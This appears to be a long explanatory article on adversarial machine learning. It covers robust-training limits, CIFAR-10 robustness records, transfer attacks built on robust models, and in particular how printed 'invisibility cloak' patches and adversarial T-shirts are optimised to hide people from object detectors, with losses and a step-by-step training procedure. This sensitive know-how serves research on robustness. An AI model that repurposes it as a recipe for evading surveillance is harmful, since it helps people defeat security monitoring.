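They also discussed ways around the result. A classifier could answer "don't know" for most possible images, although an attacker could still alter real images to get that answer. It is also possible that adversarial examples exist but are too hard to compute.

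The researchers then tested whether high-resolution images are harder to defend. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles the Euclidean length of both the image and the perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier, so higher resolution alone does not make images harder to defend. CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers of enlarged digits with almost the same number of pixels, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U. They concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", since the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how perturbations are measured.

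### What the best models use

As of late 2026, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 appears to be Wu and colleagues' 74.97%. The table gives results under AutoAttack with a budget of 8. In WideResNet names, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

| Model | Year | Generated images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training, WideResNet | 2019 | none | 86.11% | 41.47% |
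| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 2019 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, large transformer | 2025 | 50 million | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Small differences near the top of the table may not hold under attacks adapted to each model. One model outside the table scored 75.28% under standard AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design.

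The 2023 model used the same network design as the 2021 model and half as many generated images, but it did better, probably because its images came from a better diffusion model. Longer training also helped Wu and colleagues' large transformer, which reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000.

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, found a further use for the diffusion model. During adversarial training, they also trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representation of each image. This raised a base-size transformer from 71.31% to 72.03% robust accuracy and from 94.35% to 95.13% clean accuracy. The finished classifier runs without the diffusion model, so using it takes no extra computation.

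It is less clear why generated images help so much. Bartoldson and colleagues found that more realistic images gave better results, but Huang and colleagues suspect that realism is not the main reason, citing evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

The diffusion models learned from CIFAR-10's own training images, and Wu and colleagues attribute part of their gain to a closer match between the training and test data. A generator that imitates one benchmark very well may improve the score on that benchmark more than robustness on other photographs.

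On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues started with networks that had already learned general visual features from a large image collection, then added 4 million generated images. At a budget of 4, a convolutional network reached 76.30% clean accuracy and 56.42% under AutoAttack. At the same budget, the free ResNet-50 from 2019 had 60.2% clean accuracy and 31.8% under a weaker attack. Larger networks could exceed 56.42%, because theirs were base-size and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that larger models generally do better on ImageNet.

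### A predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scaling could go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted the loss, which combined performance on clean and attacked images, to a formula of this form:

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. A, B, a and b are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and unlimited data. B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are.

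With realistic images, the formula implies that N and D should increase at about the same rate. It also showed that the previous record model, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training budget. A network with 79 million weights then beat that model, 71.59% to 70.69%, with the same amount of training computation.

They predicted that even with perfect generated data and unlimited computation, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time. Their best model used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates across about nine orders of magnitude, and it applies to WideResNets. Wu and colleagues' transformer has since passed the 2024 record with a sixth as many generated images, but only by 1.3 points.

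To find out why performance might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Three team members and GPT-4 tried to label the attacked versions. If people labeled all the other images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39% of these, the image seemed to show something else, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. As in the striped example, the budget is sometimes large enough to change the correct answer. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

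Three labellers from the same team are too few for a precise estimate. They also misclassified some of the unaltered images, so the attack did not cause every human error. But the study shows that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, and that most of the model's failures were real.

### Robust models as a source of attacks

Robust training can also put other people's models at risk. *Defense That Attacks* tested whether adversarial examples made on a robust model transfer better than those made on an ordinary one. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa used Free-4 with a budget of 2 to train 36 ImageNet architectures, and took ordinary versions of the same architectures from a public library.

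For the main comparison, the researchers made attacks on four small architectures and tried them on eight larger ones, with an ordinary and a robust version of each. The attack, momentum integrated gradients, averages gradients over copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness, which makes it less dependent on the details of one network. The table shows the target models' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images with a budget of 16.

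| Attack made on | Robust targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust models | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary models | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Attacks made on robust models were more effective than those made on ordinary models, by about 6 points against ordinary targets and by 35 points against robust ones. Someone who tests a robust model only with attacks made on ordinary models would therefore greatly overestimate its resistance to black-box attacks. The pattern held when attacks were transferred between convolutional networks and transformers.

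Awad and colleagues attribute this to the features that the models use. In the examples they inspected, a robust network relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Different networks are more likely to share features like the head, body and legs, so attacks on those features should transfer better. A few pictures are weak evidence, but the explanation fits a finding cited by Bartoldson and colleagues that adversarial examples fool people more easily when the attacked network is robust.

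The test used a budget eight times as large as the one in training, so it doesn't show how well these attacks transfer within the range the defence was meant to cover. All the robust models came from free training, and other methods might give different results.

Some of the models were also weak examples of free training. Awad and colleagues' ResNet-50 had 31.5% accuracy under PGD-20 at a budget of 2, whereas the original Free-4 version had 43.4% under the stronger PGD-100. They used smaller attack steps and stopped training their convolutional networks early based on clean-image performance. Either choice could have reduced robustness.

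Using a larger model also does not by itself make free training work better. The largest of their models, a transformer with 304 million weights, had the best clean accuracy at 72.4%. But its accuracy under PGD-20 was 36.6%, compared with 40.8% for a convolutional network with 67 million weights.

### Who can afford robust training

A university group can now train many robust ImageNet models. Awad and colleagues, who work in Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, trained all 36 of their models on processors that Google lends to researchers. Many users don't need to train a model, because the software described in *RobustBench* offers more than 80 robust models for download. Attackers can also download these models and use them to make transferable attacks like those Awad and colleagues measured.

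Even a record CIFAR-10 model takes less computing to train than the size of its dataset suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 10²¹ operations would take one top GPU about a month at full theoretical speed, and longer in practice. Wu and colleagues trained their large transformer on a TPU v4-256, a cluster of Google's AI processors. At the speed they report, 10,000 epochs of 50,000 images would take about 43 hours.

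Finding a good training recipe takes much more computation than the final run. Bartoldson and colleagues used over 10²² operations in hundreds of training runs, roughly ten times the computation needed to train their best model. Many researchers still work at a smaller scale. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests its method on networks no larger than a WideResNet-34-10, trained for 100 epochs with ten-step PGD.

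Attacks that need less computation would reduce these totals by a limited factor. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training update take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Without any of that overhead, their best run would still take more than 10²⁰ operations, because it trains a large network on 500 million samples. Nobody has shown that free training would reach the same accuracy at that scale.

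It is unclear how many deployed vision models use adversarial training. A company that adopts it accepts more errors on ordinary images in exchange for protection against an attacker who may never appear. On CIFAR-10, even the best model misclassifies a quarter of the attacked images, and its training did not include visible patches.

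## How the invisibility cloak pattern is computed

Wu and colleagues at Maryland and Facebook AI computed the cloak's pattern by keeping a detector's weights fixed and using gradients to change the colours of a patch until the detector's scores for people fell. They wanted a single pattern that would hide different people in different scenes and still work when printed or used against detectors it was not made for.

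### Priors, scores and overlapping boxes

A detector has to find an unknown number of objects of different sizes, so it scores a large set of candidate boxes, called priors, spread over the image.

Redmon and Farhadi (2016), in *YOLO9000*, introduced YOLOv2, a one-stage detector, which produces boxes and labels in a single pass. Its layers reduce the image to a feature map, a coarse grid whose cells each hold a list of numbers describing one part of the image and its surroundings. The grid has one cell for every 32 by 32 pixels, and each cell has five priors of different shapes. For the 640-by-640 images that Wu and colleagues used, the total is:

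(640/32) × (640/32) × 5 = 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 priors

Redmon and Farhadi chose the five shapes by clustering the boxes in the training data, which favoured tall, thin ones. For each prior, the network outputs four numbers that fit the box to a nearby object, a raw objectness score and a score for each class. The horizontal position and width of the box are:

centre = c + σ(t₁)

width = p · exp(t₂)

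Here c is the position of the cell, p is the width of the prior, and t₁ and t₂ are outputs of the network. The vertical position and height are computed the same way. The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. YOLOv2 also applies σ to the raw objectness score, so that 2 becomes 0.88, 0 becomes 0.5 and −3 becomes 0.05.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. A region proposal network scores each prior for whether it contains an object of any kind, and a second network classifies the contents of the best ones. Each position has nine priors, in three sizes and three shapes, so an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 20,000. Removing near-duplicates leaves about 2,000, and in most of their tests Ren and colleagues passed the best 300 to the second stage.

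Both detectors find the same object many times, and non-maximum suppression removes the repeats. It keeps the highest-scoring box, discards every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 pixels tall, and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right of the other, they share 16,000 pixels and cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67.

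Some newer detectors skip this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns to output one box per object, with at most 300 boxes per image. It has class scores but no separate objectness score, so an attacker would have to lower the score for "person". *TrackFlood* (2026) reports that the model has 8,400 candidate boxes at 640 by 640 pixels, about four times as many as YOLOv2.

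### Average precision

Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy by its average precision (AP), which combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of the labelled objects it finds. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled box exceeds a set threshold, often 0.5.

Both quantities depend on the minimum score the user sets for accepting a box. Varying that minimum traces out a curve of precision against recall, and AP is the area under the curve (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018, *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*). On the 0 to 100 scale, a perfect detector has an AP of 100.

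Suppose some test images contain four people. In order of score, the detector's boxes are correct, correct, wrong and correct, and it misses the fourth person. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first person, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The simplest way to compute the area is to average these values over all four people, counting zero for the one it missed:

(1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.69, or an AP of 69

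If a patch erases the second person, AP falls to 42. If it only lowers the second person's score to just below that of the wrong box, AP falls to 60, even though the detector still finds the same three people. A lower AP therefore does not always mean that someone has become invisible.

### Why a detector is harder to fool

A person 160 pixels wide and 480 pixels tall in a 640-by-640 image covers 5 by 15 cells of YOLOv2's grid, with 375 priors centred in those cells. If the patch lowers only the best score, from 0.9 to 0.1, non-maximum suppression keeps the next-best box, which might score 0.8, and the detector still finds the person. To hide the person, the patch must push the score of every overlapping prior below the detection threshold.

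A patch on the chest can affect so many priors, including those centred well beyond its edges, because each cell's scores depend on a wide area of the image. In the two networks that Ren and colleagues tested, this area was 171 or 228 pixels across.

Patches that fool classifiers work poorly against detectors. In a supplement to their paper, Wu and colleagues tested a classifier patch of the kind that turned Brown and colleagues' banana into a toaster. They placed it over people in images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and ran a version of Faster R-CNN:

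| Patch over each person | AP for people |
|---|---|
| None | 78.7 |
| Classifier patch | 51.9 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 |
| Patch optimised against this detector | 24.5 |

The grey patch can only hide part of the body, yet it reduced detection more than the classifier patch did, so an attack on a detector needs its own objective.

### The printed board that came first

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, had already found an objective that worked on YOLOv2. They printed a patch about 40 cm square on a board, which a person held in front of the body. To compute the patch, they minimised:

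L = α · L_nps + β · L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_tv penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and L_nps penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce well. The weights α and β set the strength of these two penalties.

Thys and colleagues also tried lowering the "person" class score, alone or multiplied by the objectness score. They drew each patch onto photographs of pedestrians from the Inria dataset and counted how many people YOLOv2 still found:

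| Score minimised | People still found |
|---|---|
| Objectness | 26.5% |
| Objectness × class score | 39.3% |
| Class score | 77.6% |
| None (random noise patch) | 87.1% |

These are percentages of the people that YOLOv2 found without a patch, because the researchers used the detector's own boxes as the correct answers.

The class score was a poor target because a patch can lower it by making the detector report a different object. One of their patches, which minimised the product of the class and objectness scores, came to resemble a teddy bear, a class YOLOv2 had learned from COCO. Lowering only the objectness score avoids this problem.

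Thys and colleagues filmed people holding the printed board and reported that it worked quite well, but they gave no success rate. The board had to be in the right position, and the patches transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

### Optimising the patch

Wu and colleagues started from 10,000 randomly chosen COCO images that contained people. Their patch was 250 by 150 pixels with three colour values each, so the optimiser had 112,500 numbers to adjust, all random at first. Each round of training had five steps:

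1. Take a random batch of images and run the detector to find the people in them.
2. Scale a copy of the patch to each detected person and draw it over them, with random changes of brightness, contrast, position and angle.
3. Run the detector on the altered images and compute the loss from its scores.
4. Work backwards through the detector and the drawing step to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel of the patch.
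5. Change the patch slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The same patch appears on every person, so its gradient combines information from all of them. The patch is a universal perturbation confined to one region, and the optimiser improves it with every batch, as in the Maryland group's earlier universal adversarial training. Here, however, the detector's weights stay fixed, so it does not learn to resist the attack.

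The detector's own boxes determine where each copy of the patch goes, so an attacker doesn't need hand-labelled images and could use footage from the place where the patch will be worn or carried. Thys and colleagues noted this about their similar procedure.

For Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues trained the patch on images with a shorter side of 250 pixels and tested it at 800 pixels. They trained at the lower resolution because it produced more effective attacks.

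### The objectness loss

Let P be the patch, I an image and R_θ(I, P) the image after the drawing step, where θ stands for the random changes. The detector gives each prior i a score Sᵢ. Wu and colleagues defined the loss as:

L_obj(P) = E over θ and I of [ Σᵢ max(Sᵢ(R_θ(I, P)) + 1, 0)² ]

A positive score means that the detector places an object or person at that prior, and a negative one means that it doesn't. The loss penalises every score above −1. Suppose three priors score 2, −0.5 and −3:

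| Score S | max(S + 1, 0)² | Rate of change, 2 · max(S + 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 |

The total loss is 9.25, nearly all of it from the first prior. The last column shows how strongly a small change in each score affects the loss. Lowering the first score slightly reduces the loss six times as much as lowering the second by the same amount, and lowering the third doesn't reduce it at all. If the loss were the sum of the scores, lowering the third from −3 to −4 would reduce it as much as lowering the first from 2 to 1, although only the change to the first score brings the person closer to going undetected.

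The extra 1 provides a safety margin. A prior with a score of −0.1 is already below the threshold of zero, but a small change in lighting could raise it back above zero. The optimiser therefore keeps lowering the score until it reaches −1, which the logistic function turns into 0.27.

Thys and colleagues' loss uses only the highest score in each image. If three overlapping priors score 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8, its gradient depends only on the first. The optimiser can still lower all three by switching between them, but each step may raise the scores it leaves out. The derivatives of Wu and colleagues' loss with respect to the three scores are 6, 5.8 and 5.6, so all three affect each step.

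The meaning of S depends on the detector. For one-stage detectors, Wu and colleagues used the strength of the "person" class. For two-stage detectors, they used the first stage's objectness scores, which cover every kind of object.

Low first-stage scores may not hide a person from a two-stage detector. In Ren and colleagues' design, the first stage passes on a fixed number of its highest-ranked priors, whatever their scores. Priors covering a person could still reach the second stage if few others scored higher. The second network, for which the loss has no term, might then recognise the person.

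### Averaging over transformations

The E in the loss is an average over images and over random changes to the patch. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this technique as expectation over transformation. Ordinary adversarial examples often stopped working when the camera moved or the light changed, so the researchers included such changes in the optimisation. To make a classifier report a chosen class y, they searched for an altered input x′ that maximises:

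E over t of [ log P(y | t(x′)) ]

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, and P is the probability that the classifier assigns to class y. The average over all possible transformations is impossible to compute exactly, so the method draws new ones at each step and averages their gradients. It also penalises visible differences from the original, which the cloak's designers had no need to do.

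Athalye and colleagues used the method to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that an ImageNet classifier would label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong class 16 times and a turtle twice. A baseball meant to be classified as an espresso worked less well. It was labelled an espresso 59 times and a baseball 10 times.

Athalye and colleagues found that robustness to a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the object. A patch can already use any colour, but it has a limited number of pixels, and a pattern that has to work at many angles may work less well at any one of them. The patch is also optimised for average loss rather than the worst case that Mądry and colleagues used in adversarial training, so it can have a low average loss and still fail completely under a few unusual conditions.

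### The smoothness penalty

Wu and colleagues added a small penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels, known as total variation. The full problem is:

minimise over P: L_obj(P) + γ · TV(P)

Thys and colleagues, who used the same kind of penalty, wrote it as:

TV(P) = Σ √((p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j})² + (p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1})²)

The sum runs over all pixels p_{i,j}. It is zero for a patch of one colour and large for random noise.

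Most people in COCO images are small, so the software usually has to shrink the patch when drawing it. If it shrinks the patch to 50 by 30 pixels, it may read as few as 1,500 of the 37,500 pixels. Pixels that it almost never reads get almost no gradient from the detector, so without the penalty they would keep their random starting colours. The penalty pulls their colours towards those of neighbouring pixels.

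Wu and colleagues set γ low enough to avoid visibly distorting the pattern. In a digital test on Faster R-CNN, the patch reduced AP to 24.5 with the penalty and to 26.9 without it, so the smoothness penalty made the patch slightly more effective.

### Training against several detectors

A patch that exploits the habits of one detector may fail on another. To make black-box attacks more likely to succeed, Wu and colleagues also optimised patches against several detectors at once, using the loss:

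L_ens(P) = E over θ and I of [ Σᵢ,ⱼ max(Sᵢ⁽ʲ⁾(R_θ(I, P)) + 1, 0)² ]

Sᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ is the score that detector j gives to prior i. Two of the ensembles combined YOLOv2 with a version of Faster R-CNN, and a third added YOLOv3. In some ensembles, the researchers replaced the public Faster R-CNN weights with ones they had trained from scratch.

The sum weights every prior equally, regardless of detector. A detector with more priors above −1 therefore has more influence on the patch, and the optimiser may leave another detector's few remaining high scores in place if they are hard to lower.

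### Warping fabric and the adversarial T-shirt

Rotating and slanting a flat patch doesn't reproduce the folds of a shirt. For one version of the pattern, Wu and colleagues added random crumpling with a thin-plate spline, a formula that bends an image smoothly around a set of control points. It moves a pixel at position (x, y) in each direction by:

a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σᵢ cᵢ · U(rᵢ), with U(r) = r² log r

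Here rᵢ is the distance from the pixel to control point i. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole image, and the sum adds local bends.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, used the same formula with measured deformations. They filmed people walking in shirts printed with a checkerboard, located the corners of its squares in each frame, and fitted a spline to their movement. They applied these warps to a pattern while optimising it on about 2,000 frames. They also modelled how printing changes colours, whereas Wu and colleagues varied only brightness and contrast.

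For YOLOv2, Xu and colleagues minimised the highest person score among boxes that overlap the wearer:

f = max over j of [ max(pⱼ, ν) · 1(overlapⱼ > η) ]

The last factor is 1 if box j overlaps the wearer by more than η and 0 otherwise. Like the −1 in Wu and colleagues' loss, the floor ν means that lowering a score below ν has no further benefit.

The pattern hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 74% of digitally altered frames and in 57% of frames showing a real shirt. The figures for Faster R-CNN were 61% and 47%. A frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer and still found a person in ordinary clothes. When the researchers recomputed Thys and colleagues' patch on their own frames and printed it on a shirt, it succeeded against YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames.

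The T-shirt worked best within about 20 degrees of facing the camera and at distances of up to 4 metres. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern was out of sight. Sitting down, which also hid part of it, reduced success to 32%, compared with 63% for running in place.

These success rates also depend on the detection threshold. Xu and colleagues ignored any box that scored below 0.7, while Thys and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4. A person with a score of 0.6 would count as hidden in the T-shirt tests but as detected in the board tests. Xu and colleagues' choice was defensible, since both detectors still found more than 97% of people in normal clothing at 0.7.

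Without the warping model, the T-shirt's success rate against YOLOv2 fell from 74% to 48% in digital tests and from 57% to 37% with real shirts. In Wu and colleagues' tests, however, the warped pattern did worse than the plain one, even on clothes, which they attributed to the harder optimisation. The difference probably comes from how the warps were generated. Random crumpling may include many shapes that a worn shirt rarely takes, and optimising the patch to handle them would weaken it.

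Xu and colleagues also found that weakening the smoothness penalty raised digital success against YOLOv2 from 74% to 82% but lowered physical success from 57% to 51%, probably because cameras don't capture fine detail well. Wu and colleagues compared patterns with and without the penalty only digitally, so their results may understate how much the penalty helps a printed pattern.

To attack both detectors with one shirt, Xu and colleagues let the weights of the detectors vary:

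min over δ, max over w of [ Σⱼ wⱼφⱼ(δ) − (γ/2) · ‖w − 1/N‖² ]

Here δ is the pattern, φⱼ is its average loss on detector j, N is the number of detectors, and the weights wⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1. The maximisation puts more weight on the detector that the pattern currently fools least, and the last term keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. The full objective also includes the smoothness penalty. This weighting addresses the imbalance that an unweighted sum like Wu and colleagues' can produce. Compared with equal weights, it raised digital success against Faster R-CNN from 32% to 47% and lowered it against YOLOv2 from 60% to 53%.

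| | Thys and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed on | board | T-shirt | posters and sweatshirts |
| Training images | Inria pedestrian photographs | about 2,000 video frames | 10,000 COCO photographs |
| Scores lowered (YOLOv2) | highest objectness score in the image | highest person score over the wearer | all scores above −1 |
| Detectors attacked in training | YOLOv2 | YOLOv2, Faster R-CNN | YOLOv2, YOLOv3, two versions of Faster R-CNN |
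| Fabric model | none | warps measured on filmed shirts | random warps, in one version |

Wu and colleagues mainly added a loss that covers many priors at once and a much broader set of training scenes and detectors. Xu and colleagues modeled cloth more realistically but trained on video from only a few locations. The greater variety in the Maryland work let the researchers compare patches across detectors, datasets and object classes, and then measure how much of the effect remained on posters and sweatshirts.

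## How well the cloak worked on screen, on posters and on clothes

Wu and colleagues found that the pattern they optimised against YOLOv2 removed most of that detector's ability to find people when tested digitally. A sweatshirt printed with the pattern hid its wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time and worked poorly against other detectors. They also tested posters and small paper models to find out at what stage between screen and clothing the pattern became less effective.

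### Separating the pattern from the covering

In the digital tests, software drew a patch over each person in COCO photographs, and the researchers computed the detector's average precision (AP) for people. Any patch hides part of the body, so a lower AP doesn't prove that the pattern affected the detector. The researchers therefore repeated the test with unoptimised patches, including plain grey, random noise and a crop from Georges Seurat's *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, which looks much like the YOLOv2 patch.

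The table gives AP for people. C4 and FPN are versions of Faster R-CNN. C4 proposes boxes from features at one resolution, while FPN uses several. The retrained YOLOv2 has the same design as the public one, but the team trained its weights from scratch.

| Patch over each person | C4 | FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv2, retrained | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 81.6 |
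| Random noise | 53.0 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 70.0 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 47.1 | 65.6 |
| Seurat painting | 47.9 | 51.6 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 62.6 |
| Optimised on C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 42.6 | 57.6 |
| Optimised on FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 12.9 | 40.2 |
| Optimised on YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 18.1 |
| Optimised on YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 15.9 | 17.8 |
| Optimised on YOLOv2 and FPN | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 11.3 | 39.0 |

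A plain grey patch lowered YOLOv2's AP by 15.6 points, from 63.6 to 48.0. The YOLOv2 patch lowered it by 52.9 points, to 10.7, so roughly 37 of those points came from the pattern and the rest from covering part of the body.

Covering part of the person matters more for Faster R-CNN. On the C4 version, a plain grey patch lowered the score by 32.8 points and the patch optimised against that detector lowered it by 54.2, so covering without an adversarial pattern produced about three fifths of the full drop.

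A grey patch gives only a rough measure of the effect of covering part of an image. Random noise hides the same area, but it lowered AP less than grey did on every detector. Wu and colleagues also searched for the single colour that hurt YOLOv2 most, but it did no better than ordinary grey, at 48.5 AP. In their supplement, they tried crops from photographs of cats and dogs on the two Faster R-CNN detectors, and AP fell to between 48 and 51, close to the figures for grey.

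The painting did slightly better than grey on the YOLO detectors in the table and slightly worse on Faster R-CNN, so its resemblance to the YOLOv2 patch gave it very little of that patch's effect.

### Other detectors, datasets and objects

The YOLOv2 patch worked even better on the retrained copy of YOLOv2 than on the original, cutting AP from 62.7 to 7.5. In this case, an attacker who knew the design but not the weights would have been just as effective. The YOLOv3 patch worked less well on a retrained copy, where AP was 36.1, compared with 17.8 with the public weights. It still lowered AP more than a grey patch, which left the retrained copy at 57.5.

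Patches transferred unevenly between detector designs. The YOLOv2 patch lowered both versions of Faster R-CNN to about 21, at least as low as the patches made for those detectors did. One possible reason is that the loss used to train the Faster R-CNN patches covered only the detector's first stage. The C4 patch lowered scores only 10 points more than the grey patch on YOLOv2 and 8 points more on YOLOv3. The FPN patch transferred much better, so the paper's remark that Faster R-CNN patches are not very effective against YOLO fits the C4 patch best.

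Wu and colleagues report that every optimised patch lowered AP by at least 29% on every detector. The smallest relative drop was for the C4 patch on YOLOv3, where AP fell from 81.6 to 57.6. A grey patch would have caused two thirds of that drop.

Optimising a patch against several detectors often weakened its transfer, although the method was meant to improve it. Adding FPN to YOLOv2 in training raised YOLOv3's AP from 18.1 to 39.0, which means the patch hid people less well. Another ensemble included YOLOv3 itself and still left its AP at 29.8. Further optimising the finished YOLOv2 patch against FPN made it slightly weaker even on FPN, where AP rose from 21.5 to 24.2. The patch trained on YOLOv2 alone worked best overall across these detectors.

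Ensemble patches were the most effective on photographs from outside COCO. The researchers applied patches trained on COCO to people in Pascal VOC and the Inria pedestrian photographs, and tested them against the two Faster R-CNN designs. In the hardest test, the detectors were trained on VOC and run on Inria images, so the attacker's data matched neither set. Detectors trained on COCO resisted the patches better than those trained on VOC.

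The patches also hid things other than people. The team optimised separate patches to hide buses and horses, then tested all three kinds on the 20 object classes in VOC, with a grey patch as a control. The person patch suppressed almost every class, which the team thought might be because people appear in photographs alongside most other objects. A simpler explanation for the bus and horse patches is that the team made them against Faster R-CNN, whose first-stage scores cover objects of every kind, so a patch that lowers those scores for a bus should lower them for other objects too.

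Goldstein described the same effect in the physical world when he answered questions on Reddit in 2022 as tomgoldsteincs. He wrote that draping the pattern over a chair hides the chair from the detector, and that when a rider wears the pattern, the detector often misses the horse as well.

### Posters at fifteen places

For the first physical test, the team printed ten patches as posters and photographed people holding them at 15 places. At each place they took four photographs per poster, from two distances and with the poster at two heights. This gave 600 photographs, and another 30 without a poster brought the total to 630.

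They computed AP and also sorted the results into three groups:

- **Success:** the detector draws no box for the person with the pattern.
- **Partial success:** it draws a box that covers less than half of the person.
- **Failure:** it detects the person.

For YOLOv2, a box counted if its score was above zero. For the other detectors, the researchers used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on a separate set of COCO images.

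The value of a partial success depends on what the detector is for. An alarm that goes off whenever the detector finds a person would sound whether the box covered the whole body or only the legs.

The optimised patterns lowered AP and hid people more often than the control posters did, and the YOLOv2 patch gave the lowest AP overall. Patches that did well on screen generally did well on paper, but all of them were weaker on paper. The FPN version of Faster R-CNN was the hardest to fool. On screen, the YOLOv2 patch cut its AP from 82.2 to 21.5, but the detector performed only slightly worse when people held up the posters.

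One control was the YOLOv2 poster held upside down. It has the same colours and shapes as the upright poster and hides as much of the body, but it performed poorly, so a busy pattern of the right size and colour is not enough to fool the detector. Wu and colleagues concluded that the patch exploits specialised behaviour that the detector has learned, rather than a general weakness.

*Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) also found that orientation matters for a different kind of patch, a printed one meant to suppress every detection in a scene, even for objects it does not touch. The patch still worked when tilted by up to about 40 degrees but failed when turned by more than 20 degrees in its own plane, although its training had included rotations. A second patch, which had to overlap its target, was less affected by turning.

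Three of the other posters tested choices made during optimisation:

- One patch came from training without random changes of lighting or angle. It was worse than the standard YOLOv2 patch in AP, but the difference shrank when the researchers counted successes.
- A patch trained on Inria pedestrians instead of COCO photographs had impressive success rates on YOLOv2 and transferred less well to other detectors.
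- A patch trained with random fabric-like warps was worse than the standard one.

Posters are flat, so the poster results alone are weak evidence about the warped patch, which was meant to handle folds. But this patch also did worse than the others on screen, before it was printed, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that the warps made the optimisation harder.

FCOS was the most surprising failure. It was the most vulnerable detector in the poster test, although no patch had been optimised against a detector of its type. FCOS has no priors. It predicts a box directly from each position in its feature map, along with a "center-ness" score for how close that position is to the middle of an object. Wu and colleagues suggested that FCOS was vulnerable because a poster covers the middle of the body, the area it relies on most. But the control posters covered the same area without fooling it, so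 covering the middle cannot be the whole reason.

### Sweatshirts at ten places

The team then printed eight sweatshirts. Four carried the YOLOv2 pattern at two sizes, either as a single patch or with mirrored copies covering the whole shirt. The other four carried the warped pattern, two ensemble patterns and the YOLOv2 pattern refined against FPN. One person wore each shirt at ten places, and the researchers took four photographs at each place, front and back at two distances. They also took 40 control photographs of ordinary clothes, for a total of 360.

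Sweatshirts with YOLOv2 patterns succeeded about 50% of the time against YOLOv2 but did not transfer well to other detectors. The larger pattern worked better than the smaller one, and mirroring it across the whole shirt did not make it less effective, although nobody had optimised it for mirroring.

Each shirt appears in only 40 photographs, so a rate of 50% for one shirt means about 20 successes. Even if the photographs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 35% and 65%. Photographs taken at the same place share a background and lighting, which makes the estimate even less certain. All the photographs show the same wearer, and none were taken from the side, where Goldstein has said the cloak isn't designed to work.

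FCOS, the easiest detector to fool with a poster, was quite robust against the sweatshirts. Wu and colleagues thought this might be because a patterned sweatshirt looks more like the clothes in its training images than a person holding a poster does, but they didn't test this. Their earlier explanation doesn't fit this result well, since a sweatshirt also covers the middle of the body.

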